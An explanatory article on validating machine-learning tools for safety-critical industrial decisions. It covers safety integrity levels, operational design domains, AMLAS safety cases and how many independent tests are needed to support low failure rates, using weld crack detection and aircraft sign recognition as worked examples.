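# Validating AI tools for safety-critical industrial decisions

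## Safety functions and what validation has to show

In safety engineering, validation means showing with evidence that equipment is fit for a particular safety task. The practice is decades old and fairly settled for relays, valves and conventional software, but much less settled for machine learning, in which an algorithm derives a program's rules from examples instead of developers writing them. Industrial uses of machine learning in safety are often narrow, such as finding cracks in a weld from ultrasonic scans or stopping a machine when a person comes near. Even for a task that is easy to describe, it is hard to show that a program is reliable enough to trust with someone's hand or life. The reasons start with what engineers mean by a safety function.

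A safety function is a task that a system must perform to bring about or keep a safe state when a specific hazard arises. IEC (2004), the International Electrotechnical Commission's introductory guide to its standard on the subject, IEC 61508, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. A hazard analysis, which identifies what could hurt someone and how, shows that the safety function must apply the brake by the time the cover has risen 5 mm and stop the blade within one second. In a separate risk assessment, engineers determine how reliable the function has to be, based on how bad the injury could be (from a bruise to an amputation) and how often people lift the cover.

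The requirement applies to the whole chain: the switch on the cover, the electrical circuit, the motor and the brake. If a camera and a trained model replaced the switch, excellent image recognition would not make up for a worn brake. IEC also treats safety functions as only one way of dealing with a hazard, and puts designing the hazard out first where possible.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which limits how often a function may fail dangerously. For functions needed once a year or less, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, the limit is on the average probability that the function fails when needed. For functions in frequent or continuous use, like the blade guard, it is on the number of dangerous failures per hour. The instrument makers PR electronics and Pepperl+Fuchs publish the bands in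 their customer guides; the last column of the table restates the upper limits in everyday terms.

| Level | Rare use: probability of failure on demand | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit in everyday terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 failure in 10 demands, or in about 11 years of running |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 100 demands, or in about 114 years |
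| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 1,000 demands, or in about 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 10,000 demands, or in about 11,400 years |

The blade guard in the example needs SIL 2. So does a pressure-relief function that IEC (2022) describes in a later overview. When the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, a valve must open within 2 seconds, and the function must cut the risk by a factor of 150. That factor is the reciprocal of the probability that the function fails on demand, so the probability is 1/150, or about 0.0067, which is within the SIL 2 band.

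Engineers can estimate how often a relay will wear out, but not how often a design mistake will cause a failure, since the mistake is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the right circumstances arise. IEC calls such failures systematic, and the evidence suggests that they are the majority. It cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents in which control systems had failed. The primary cause was in the specification in 44% of them, in design and implementation in 15%, and in changes after commissioning in 20%. The sample is small and the study covered control systems in general, but the finding probably applies even more strongly to machine learning, because a trained model does not wear out. When it gives a wrong answer on sound hardware, either it would have given the same answer on the day training ended or something around it has changed.

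IEC 61508 prescribes a lifecycle to guard against systematic failures. Engineers define the scope, analyse the hazards, write the safety requirements and allocate them to particular systems. They then build, install and validate those systems, and manage them through operation and maintenance until decommissioning. Anyone who modifies a system goes back to the earliest phase the change affects and works forward from there.

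### How a model learns its task, and what it lacks

Suppose a firm wants a model that finds cracks in ultrasonic images of welds. Specialists first label a few thousand images as cracked or sound. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs the images through the model, compares each output with the specialist's label, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Developers then use a second set of images to choose between versions of the model. They call this the validation set, though it has nothing to do with validation in the safety engineer's sense. They keep a third set, the test set, unused until the end, and the model's error rate on it is an estimate of its error rate on new welds.

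The estimate is good only if the test images are independent of the training images and resemble what the plant will produce. If slices of the same weld are in both sets, the model can score well by, in effect, memorising that weld. It can also score well by relying on irrelevant features of the images. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a model for telling bears from dogs that turned out to depend on snow in the background. More test pictures from the same collection would not have exposed this, since the snow would have been in those too.

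Developers can also let a model keep learning while it is in service, but this conflicts with the lifecycle. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, notes that every change to a safety system requires a new impact assessment and new checks before the system returns to service. Developers can avoid this conflict by using a frozen model, whose parameters they fix and keep under version control, so that the plant uses the same model they tested.

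Freezing the model does not solve a deeper problem, which is that its behaviour cannot be traced to written requirements. With conventional software, engineers write down what the program must do, break that down into more detailed requirements, and trace each one to the code that fulfils it. Reviewers can read the code and follow the logic, which they need to do because even an ordinary program has too many possible states to test them all. A learned model's specification, as the National Academies put it, is the set of training examples, and that set is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Developers therefore rely on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two familiar ones should get a response between theirs, but some learning algorithms do not behave that way.

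Engineers also can't easily fill the gap by writing the missing requirement. Nobody knows how to define "a crack" in terms of pixel values, which is why the firm turned to machine learning. IET's *Artificial intelligence and functional safety* says that AI software is too complex for engineers to write detailed requirements and check its behaviour against them. Mathematicians can prove that a small network's answer will stay the same when an image is altered in certain tiny ways, but such proofs cover only narrow classes of change and do not scale to large networks. The National Academies conclude that verification has to rely on testing.

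Testing is the main tool available for a learned model, yet IET thinks it unlikely that testing alone can demonstrate the failure rates in the SIL table. At the upper limit of SIL 2, a function in continuous use fails dangerously about once every 114 years, and no project can wait that long to observe a single failure.

IET recommends an approach from ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in functional safety. Engineers should apply the existing standards to all conventional parts of the system, which usually make up most of it. For the learned part, they should find principles equivalent to those behind the standards and argue that they are equivalent. If they cannot, they should keep the AI away from anything that affects safety.

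The National Academies find that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards. Much of their analysis concerns vehicles on open roads, where new kinds of object keep turning up, but they grant that an industrial robot's environment can be fairly predictable. An industrial tool's best hope of meeting those standards is a narrow functional scope, meaning a written statement of what the tool decides, which inputs it uses, and how people or machines use its output. A tool that examines one type of weld with one type of probe leaves much less unspecified than a car on open roads does.

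### Faults and insufficiencies

A camera and a model might be used to stop a saw when a person comes within two metres. If the camera's cable breaks and the saw keeps running, the system has a fault, because something that used to work has stopped working. The system can also fail while the cable, the camera and the computer all work as their makers intended. For example, the model may not classify a worker kneeling behind a pallet in a grey raincoat as a person. This is called an insufficiency. IET describes insufficiencies as deficiencies in the intended functionality, and engineers discuss the problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

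Insufficiencies existed before machine learning. IET gives the example of a rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light, which looks complete but doesn't cover a stuck signal or a police officer waving the driver through. Machine learning makes insufficiencies harder to find because there is no written rule for a reviewer to read and object to.

The usual defences against faults do little against insufficiencies. A second identical camera helps when the first loses power, but if both feed copies of the same model, both copies will probably miss the kneeling man. Self-diagnosis doesn't help either, because every component would pass. Engineers deal with faults using failure-rate data, periodic tests and spare channels. For insufficiencies, they need evidence about which situations the tool will encounter, which of those it can handle, and whether anything detects the ones it can't.

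### Verification, validation and qualification

In safety engineering, verification establishes that a product meets its written requirements, while validation establishes that it meets the needs of a specific intended use. IET summarizes the two checks as "have we built it right?" and "have we built the right thing?"

A crack detector can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the requirement is to find 95% of cracks deeper than 3 mm in a given set of test images, and the model finds 97%. It passes verification. Validation should reveal whether the cracks that threaten this particular pipe are shallower than 3 mm, whether the plant's own probe gives noisier images than the laboratory's, and whether inspectors misread the marks on the screen. Validation matters more for learned models because the requirements used to verify them tend to be sparse. The National Academies want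 a separate team to do both verification and validation and to set its own data requirements, so that the tests do not miss the same problems the developers missed.

Qualification is a formal demonstration to an independent body that an inspection or safety tool meets its stated requirement. A developer can verify and validate a tool honestly in private, but to qualify it, the developer must convince someone with no stake in the product.

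### Four roles for the same tool

How much a developer has to prove depends on what happens to the tool's output. The crack detector could provide a second opinion, adding its marks to images that an inspector also examines in full. It could alert a person who is busy with something else. It could filter out the images it rates as sound, so that the inspector sees only the rest. Or it could trigger an automatic action, such as rejecting the part or stopping the line.

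Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Let the inspector miss one crack in ten and the model miss one in ten, and let their misses be unrelated. With the model as a second opinion, a crack escapes only when both miss it, which happens to 1 crack in 100. With the model as a filter, a crack escapes when either misses it, which happens to 19 in 100. The inspector working alone would have missed 10. So one and the same model, with one and the same test score, cuts the misses to a tenth in the first role and nearly doubles them in the other. (Real misses are not unrelated, since faint cracks are hard for everyone, and that narrows the gap at both ends.)

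For a second opinion, the developer mainly has to show that people do no worse with the tool than without it. They could do worse because an inspector who expects the model to catch flaws may look less carefully, and because false calls (reports of flaws that are not there) take up time and attention. An alert has to come early enough for someone to act on it and seldom enough that people still take it seriously. For a filter, the developer needs strong evidence that almost none of the images nobody looks at contain a crack. A filter's role in safety is easy to underrate because a person still signs the inspection report, which makes the arrangement look like human oversight.

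When a system acts automatically, nobody is there to correct the model, and the SIL table applies to the whole chain, including the model. Engineers can reduce how much they have to prove about the model by adding a simple fixed rule that overrides it outside safe limits, which IET compares to a safety jacket. The proof can then rest partly on the rule, which people can read. The harm an error could cause also matters, since an occasional wrong decision behind a solid guard may hurt no one.

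Calling a tool advisory does little to exempt it from these requirements, though developers sometimes hope it will, and IET itself mentions decision support as a use for AI that cannot meet the standards. IEC lists decision-support tools among safety-related systems wherever their errors affect safety, and it counts a human operator's critical actions as part of the safety function. If people act on the tool's advice, the developer's proof has to cover how they act on it.

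The claim that a tool is fit for its task therefore consists of several smaller claims, which need different kinds of evidence. Engineers combine them into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

| Kind of evidence | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Analysis on paper | The developer has correctly stated the task, the required performance and the operating conditions (the operational design domain) |
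| Statistical theory | A given number of test results justifies a given limit on the error rate |
| Checks and attacks on data | A good score reflects skill at the task, and neither leaked test data nor tampering explains it |
| Blind trials | The tool and its users find flaws when they do not know the true answers |
| Experiments with unfamiliar inputs | The model copes with inputs unlike its training data, or a separate monitor catches them |
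| Trials and records from working plants | Performance holds up in daily use as equipment and processes change |
| Accident investigations | The stated limits on use matter, because people have come to harm where a system ran outside them |
| Surveys and tests of language models | Firms use AI in particular roles, and general-purpose chatbots can or cannot do particular safety work |

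## Analysis before testing: defining the task, the conditions and the required performance

A plant manager's goal of using "AI to make weld inspection safer" can't be tested, because no result would count as failure. A testable claim would be that, in carbon-steel pipe welds scanned under stated conditions, the inspection misses at most one in 1,000 of the cracks that could burst the pipe. Engineers turn the goal into such a claim by analysis, mostly before anyone trains a model. This analysis matters because faulty specifications were the most common primary cause in the Health and Safety Executive's study of control-system incidents.

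### Writing the functional scope

In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) follow draft guidance from Europe's aviation regulator and start by listing everyone who will use the system, with their tasks and expertise. Developers then describe how people do the job now, why that should change, and how the new system and its users will divide the work. They also write step-by-step scenarios, including some outside the system's design conditions, so that a reader without technical training can see what would happen.

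For an invented crack detector at a chemical plant, the resulting functional scope might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sensor | One named model of ultrasonic probe; the operator checks it on a reference block at the start of each shift |
| Input | Cross-section images of one circumferential weld in a carbon-steel pipe |
| Decision | Whether the weld contains a crack 3 mm deep or deeper |
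| Output | "Examine", with the place marked on the image, or "no crack found" |
| User | A certified ultrasonic inspector with two days' training on the tool |
| Permitted use | Choosing which welds the inspector examines; the others return to service |
| Excluded uses | Stainless steel; repaired welds; other probes; measuring a crack's depth; deciding whether a repair can wait |

The permitted use makes this tool a filter, the role that demands strong evidence about misses.

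The task definition lists excluded uses because people use tools in ways the developers did not intend. For example, an inspector may take a small mark on the screen to mean a shallow crack and postpone the repair. The tool does not measure depth, and the developers will not test whether the size of its marks corresponds to crack depth, so no test result will support that decision.

Metallurgists have to justify the 3 mm figure separately, by calculating how deep a crack can be today without bursting the pipe before the next inspection.

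### Operating conditions as ranges

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the tool has to work. Engineers usually define it by listing parameters and giving each a range. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts the parameters into three groups: the environment outside the system, the system's own operation, and the health of its parts. For the crack detector, the environmental parameters could be a pipe diameter of 100 to 500 mm, a wall thickness of 8 to 20 mm and a paint layer of up to 0.3 mm. The operating limit could be a probe speed of 100 mm a second, and the health limit could be two dead elements out of the probe's 64.

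Some combinations of values within the five ranges may not occur in the plant. If it has no 500 mm pipe with an 8 mm wall, for example, developers would waste money making test pieces for that combination. It is more dangerous to leave out a combination that does occur. Suppose all the thick-walled welds in the data came from a single shutdown, during which a careful operator scanned slowly. The data would then include 20 mm walls and scans at 100 mm a second, but no 20 mm wall scanned at that speed, and checking each range separately would not reveal the gap.

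Collecting more data helps less than one might expect. If engineers divide each of the five ranges into low, middle and high, they get 243 combinations, so even 300 evenly spread welds would provide only about one weld per combination.

Kaakai and colleagues use the example of a flight envelope, the set of altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft may fly. A learned component handles take-off, for which the specification allows altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it and speeds from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4, where Mach 1 is the speed of sound. They then classify the data that the component could receive.

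| Category | Meaning | Example from the take-off envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data from the interior of the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter is at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level, for a model whose domain starts there |
| Corner case | Several parameters are at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft is feasible; Mach 0 at 15,000 ft is not, since no runway is that high |
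| Outlier | Data outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Wrong data that an error has moved inside the domain | The same aircraft, after a scaling mistake turns 20,000 ft into 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Data inside the listed ranges that belong outside, because the list lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, where the list omits air temperature |

These categories need different defences. A simple range check can catch an outlier. An inlier looks ordinary, so engineers need a second, dissimilar source of the same measurement to compare it with. Novelties are the hardest to defend against. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number, and in the example the model responds as if the aircraft were at Mach 0.225. Kaakai and colleagues point out that a monitor may be unable to detect such data during operation, because any relevant feature it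 could measure would already be on the list.

The list for the crack detector also omits a parameter, the temperature of the metal. Sound travels more slowly in hot steel, so an echo from a hot pipe arrives later and seems to come from deeper in the wall. An ultrasonics specialist would probably notice this omission in a review, and another specialist might notice a different one, but no review can prove that the list is complete. Kaakai and colleagues expect developers to discover some missing parameters only in testing or in service, and then to revise the domain.

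Ranges can also be wrong. In the flight example, heavily loaded cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the component's actual operating domain extends to Mach 0.5. The developers must either exclude cargo aircraft in writing or extend the range and collect data for the added speeds.

### Deriving the conditions from data

Where a plant has kept records, engineers can start from the combinations that have actually occurred. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose a method for this. They treat each recorded condition as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and around each point they place a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new condition x, they combine the values of all these functions, a₁(x) to aₙ(x), into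 one score:

a(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) × (1 − a₂(x)) × … × (1 − aₙ(x))

The score is close to 1 if x is very near one recorded condition or fairly near several. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, x counts as inside the domain. The width of each bell depends on the distance to the nearest neighbouring record. Where records are dense, the bells are wide enough to bridge the gaps between them. An isolated record gets a narrow bell, so that one stray reading does not bring a large region into the domain.

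To set the threshold, the developers hold back some of the records. If they are willing to exclude 10% of legitimate conditions by mistake, they choose the threshold that about a tenth of the held-back records fail to reach. The 10% limit is guaranteed only if future conditions resemble the recorded ones. The developers can also supply conditions they know to be unacceptable, and the algorithm then repeatedly shrinks the most influential bell until all of those conditions score below a set limit. The same records produce the same domain in any order, which makes the result easier to audit.

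Christensen and colleagues compared the new method with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. They tested both on data from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, after removing a region in which two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. On held-out points from this forbidden region, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7% and the new method 4.2%. When the new method was also given the region's recorded points as known exclusions, it accepted 0.55%. The hull did badly because it fills in any hole surrounded by data. Listing a range for each parameter has the same weakness.

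The method also excluded many points that belonged in the domain. Experts had already defined the true domain for the full collision-avoidance data, so Christensen and colleagues could check the method's results against it. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the true domain. But with the threshold set for 10% false exclusion, it accepted only 59% of the test points inside the true domain for vertical manoeuvres and 46% for horizontal ones, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of that domain. For a safety tool this is the better way to err, because a crack detector that refuses an acceptable weld only takes up some of an inspector's time.

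The results were less reassuring in an artificial five-dimensional problem with 1,000 recorded points, which is closer to what a plant might have. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the method accepted 86% of the points outside the true domain. Setting the threshold from held-back records largely fixed this. In repeated trials on three artificial domains, including the five-dimensional one, the method then rejected at least 93.6% of outside points. So the method seems usable with several parameters, provided developers set the threshold from held-back records rather than by eye.

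The method finds common conditions, which may not be safe. As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, an unsafe condition that appears in the records stays inside the domain. For example, if operators at the plant have for years scanned with too little of the gel that carries sound from the probe into the steel, the derived domain will include poor contact. The method also cannot find a parameter that nobody recorded, so the domain will have no temperature dimension if the metal's temperature is missing from the records.

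An ODD therefore still states where the developers intend the tool to work, even when they derive it from data. The validated envelope is the part of the functional scope and operating conditions for which they have evidence that the tool works well enough. Ten years of records can prove that the plant has 20 mm walls, but someone has to test the tool on 20 mm walls with known cracks to bring them into the validated envelope. Until then, the plant should not use the tool on them. Developers can also narrow the design to match the data they have. In the flight example, Kaakai and colleagues restrict the model to runways at or above sea level because they have too few take-offs from below it.

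### From a tolerable accident rate to a permitted miss rate

The remaining blank in the claim is the number. Suppose that about once a year, a weld somewhere in the plant develops a crack that will burst the pipe unless someone finds it at the next inspection. Safety engineers call such an event a demand, because it is an occasion on which the protection has to work. If the inspection misses the crack, the plant has one more layer of protection, a leak detector that closes the valves when the pipe starts to weep, and this fails one time in ten. The company has decided that it can tolerate a burst pipe once in 10,000 years. Then:

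1 demand a year × chance of a miss × 1/10 ≤ 1/10,000 a year

The chance of a miss must therefore be at most 1 in 1,000, which is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

The limit is equally sensitive to each input. With two such cracks a year, it would be one miss in 2,000, and without the leak detector it would be one in 10,000. The limit applies to the model and the inspectors together. If inspectors wrongly dismiss one in 2,000 of the dangerous cracks that the tool marks, the model can miss only about one in 2,000.

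The multiplication is valid only if the two layers fail independently, and here there is a physical reason to doubt that they do. A crack whose faces are pressed tightly together reflects less sound and lets less fluid through, so both the tool and the leak detector are more likely to miss it. If the leak detector fails on half the cracks that the tool misses, a tool that misses one in 1,000 will allow a burst about once in 2,000 years, five times the tolerable rate. To meet the target, the tool would have to miss no more than one in 5,000.

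The limit must be translated again, from cracks to images, because the model examines each image separately and one crack usually appears in several. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to do this for an aircraft system. A camera films the way ahead as the aircraft taxis, a neural network checks each image for No Entry signs, and simple software alerts the crew if the network finds a sign in at least 6 of 12 images. The crew are supposed to see the signs themselves, so a failure of the alert counts as minor, and aviation rules allow one such failure per 1,000 flight hours. An earlier fault-tree analysis, which traces an accident back through the combinations of failures that could cause it, allotted 4 failures in 10,000 flights to missed signs. An aircraft encounters two signs on an average flight, so the target for each taxi operation is half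 that, 2 in 10,000.

Let p be the chance that the network misses the sign in one image. The alert fails if the network misses it in 7 or more of the 12. If the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability:

P(alert fails) = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to k = 12

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. Pai finds that the result equals the target when p is about 0.124, and sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. At 0.1, the formula gives about one failure in 20,000. In theory, a network that misses one image in ten is good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

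The answer depends on how it is calculated. Pai started from a 2024 assessment of the same system, in which Dmitriev and colleagues used a rougher formula and accepted a per-image miss rate of 0.19 with a threshold of 5 images. With those figures, the binomial formula gives about 4 failures in 10,000, which is twice the target.

The independence assumption is a bigger problem. Twelve images taken seconds apart show the same sign in the same light, and a frozen network gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input. If dirt on the sign makes the network miss it in one image, the network will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network misses a sign in all 12 images or in none, a per-image miss rate of 0.1 means the alert fails for one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

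Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that the formula serves only to set the requirements and that developers must verify them on realistic, correlated sequences. This is reasonable as long as developers keep the requirement for whole signs (at most 2 misses in 10,000) and test against it. A developer who checked only the per-image rate could meet it and still have an unsafe system. For the crack detector, the corresponding rule is to count missed cracks and use the per-image score as a design guide.

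Pai's calculation also assumes that the camera works and stays calibrated, that no other object looks like the sign, that data arrive uncorrupted, and that the mix of inputs stays stable over time. It considers only taxi runs on which a sign is present, so it sets no limit on false alarms, and Pai concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic. An industrial developer who borrows the method should check each of these assumptions for the plant where the tool will be used. In weld inspection, it would be hard to defend the assumption that nothing else looks like the target, because the edge of a sound weld can return an echo much like a crack's.

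### Linking the steps in a safety case

By this stage, different people have made the assumptions. Metallurgists chose the 3 mm, process engineers estimated the demand rate, and data scientists decided how to count a miss. In a safety case, engineers set these out as one argument, so that a reviewer can see what depends on what. The University of York's method for learned components is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out in six stages. For the crack detector they would go roughly as follows:

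1. **Scoping.** Engineers describe the plant, the inspection and the tool's role, and record the safety requirement that falls to the tool: at most one miss in 1,000.
2. **Safety requirements for the model.** They translate this into quantities that they can measure on a model's output, and have specialists review the translation or try it in simulation.
3. **Data.** They specify what the images must cover, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
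4. **Learning.** Developers train the model and test it internally.
5. **Verification.** Engineers test the trained model against the requirements from stage 2, using the verification set.
6. **Deployment.** They install the model with the real probe and computer, and test the combination.

At each stage, engineers fill in part of a diagram of the argument. The top box contains the main claim, lower boxes contain the claims that support it, and every branch should end in evidence. The engineers attach assumptions and justifications where the argument relies on them. If verification shows that the model fails on thick walls, they return to the data, the training or the requirement, and revise the diagram.

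Much of the difficulty is in stage 2. Hawkins and Shahbeigi warn in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (2025) that traditional approaches to requirements may not apply well to machine learning. In AMLAS, engineers must always set requirements for both performance and robustness. Robustness means that the model still performs when inputs differ somewhat from the training data. Hawkins and colleagues also advise against relying on a single measure. If the crack detector marked every weld, for example, it would never miss a crack but would be useless. The engineers therefore need to limit false calls as well as missed cracks, and to require that both limits hold across the whole range of wall thickness and scanning speed.

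In stage 3, engineers check whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues give examples for accuracy and balance. In one study of eye images, researchers counted 30% fewer errors by the same model when they marked it against labels on which specialists had settled their disagreements by discussion instead of majority vote. In another case, 93.6% of the patients in the data behind a model for kidney failure were men, so its high overall accuracy was little evidence of how well it worked for women.

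All this takes a good deal of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents an AMLAS safety case for the pedestrian detector in an emergency-braking system, and reports that the process produces 34 items of evidence. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports uses of AMLAS in healthcare, road vehicles and aerospace. That suggests the method is practical, but not that it made the systems safe.

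A safety case for the model alone is also incomplete by design. AMLAS takes the requirement from stage 1 as an assumption, which engineers have to justify in the safety case for the whole system. If the leak detector actually fails one time in three, every part of the AMLAS argument can be sound and the pipe will still burst too often. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE, York's separate guidance for the system level, as sitting above AMLAS.

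Given the stated assumptions, careful analysis can establish that one miss in 1,000 would be good enough, but not that the model meets that standard. The verification stage of the diagram is therefore still empty before testing begins. To show at the usual 95% confidence that the model meets the standard, the developers would need to test it on about 3,000 independent cracks without a single miss.

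## Statistical theory: how many tests are enough

The figure of 3,000 cracks comes from a short calculation. Suppose that a tool misses each crack with probability p, regardless of what happened with earlier cracks. It then finds n cracks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, the tool will find 100 in a row about 90% of the time, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence that it does any better. It will find 2,995 in a row only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the number of clean tests that a developer needs for 95% confidence:

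n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, the number of tests needed is close to 3/p, which engineers call the rule of three. The last column of the table comes from the binomial formula and allows for one failure among the tests.

| Claim: failure probability is below | Tests needed, no failures | Tests needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

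For safety functions that are rarely used, the upper limit on the probability of failure on demand is 10% for SIL 1, 1% for SIL 2 and 0.1% for SIL 3, so the number of tests needed at the lower levels looks manageable.

The 95% means that a tool with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that the tool has a 95% chance of being good enough.

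A single failure weakens the claim considerably. With one miss in 2,995 cracks, the developer can claim only that the miss rate is below about 1 in 630. The developer can extend the test to 4,742 cracks only if the plan allowed for this in advance, because extending a test after a failure gives a bad tool a second chance to pass. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control policies learned by trial and error, uses a laxer standard, a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence. Meeting it takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three.

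A tool must be much better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. One that misses 1 crack in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of finding all 2,995 cracks. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

### From tests to hours

For a function in continuous use, the same reasoning gives a number of hours. To show that a system fails less than once in a million hours, the upper limit of SIL 2, engineers need about 3 million hours without a failure. That is 342 years on one machine, or three and a half years on 100 machines that all run the same frozen model in comparable conditions.

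Aviation needs far lower failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may fail on one 10-hour flight in a billion. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it fails. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

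Reaching the target can still take impractically long when developers repair each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a real program, whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the last of those faults would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

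Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each test in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. They set this case aside because it doesn't apply to flight controls, but it does apply to weld inspection, where a model can process stored images far faster than a plant produces them. The limit on testing there is the number of welds known to be cracked.

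Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using a different argument. If a system has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has roughly an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. Confidence that it will run for a billion hours without failing therefore requires either many billions of hours of testing or strong evidence of another kind. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, although another part of the standard accepts that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

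### What counts as one test

The formula is valid only if the tests are independent and if testers draw them as real use will. Images of one crack, like the 12 images of one taxiway sign, are not independent. Suppose the developers of the crack detector have 3,000 images, but these show only 60 different cracks, each from 50 probe positions. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this:

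effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of images per crack, and ρ is the correlation between results on the same crack. If ρ is 0, the developers have 3,000 independent tests. If ρ is 0.5, they have about 118, and a perfect score supports a miss rate of about 2.5%. If ρ is 1, they have 60 and can claim a miss rate of 5%, which is 50 times the rate they wanted to show.

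Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied networks that detect cars in laser scans, in a system that rejects detections it is too uncertain about. They asked whether two public driving datasets could show that at most 1% of accepted detections were wrong, averaged over scans. This requires at least 299 independent units to choose the uncertainty cut-off and another 368 to test it. One dataset has 6,019 validation scans, but they come from 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each. The other has 3,769 scans from 45 drives. If each recording or drive counts as one independent unit, both datasets are too small.

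Patel and Jung ran 240 comparisons of whether a cut-off chosen in one condition still met the limit in another. When they counted each scan as a test, 168 comparisons gave a definite answer. When they counted each recording, only 5 did, all at an exploratory limit of 10%. Counting recordings is safer unless someone can show that the scans are independent, but it may still overcount independent tests, since several recordings can come from the same car on the same day.

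The problem also affects tests that allow some errors. For the taxiway-sign network, Pai calculates that developers need at least 26,393 independent samples to keep the training error rate within 0.012 of the true rate. At 12 images per sign, that many images would come from only about 2,200 signs.

Statisticians can model the dependence between tests instead of assuming that the tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes a separate unknown for the probability that one failure follows another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports that such work shows even small departures from independence can change the result significantly.

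### Tests that match real use

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a simple example of the other condition. A program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another reverses the proportions and gets 86%. Both calculations are correct, but a customer in Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, would see an accuracy of 90.7%.

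Patel and Jung saw a similar effect with weather. They chose a cut-off that kept wrong detections to about 9% in clear weather, then used it in rain, where the share rose to 17%. A standard measure of how well the system separates right from wrong detections was slightly better in rain, so it did not reveal the increase. The evidence is suggestive at most, since it comes from 24 rain recordings that also differed in location and traffic.

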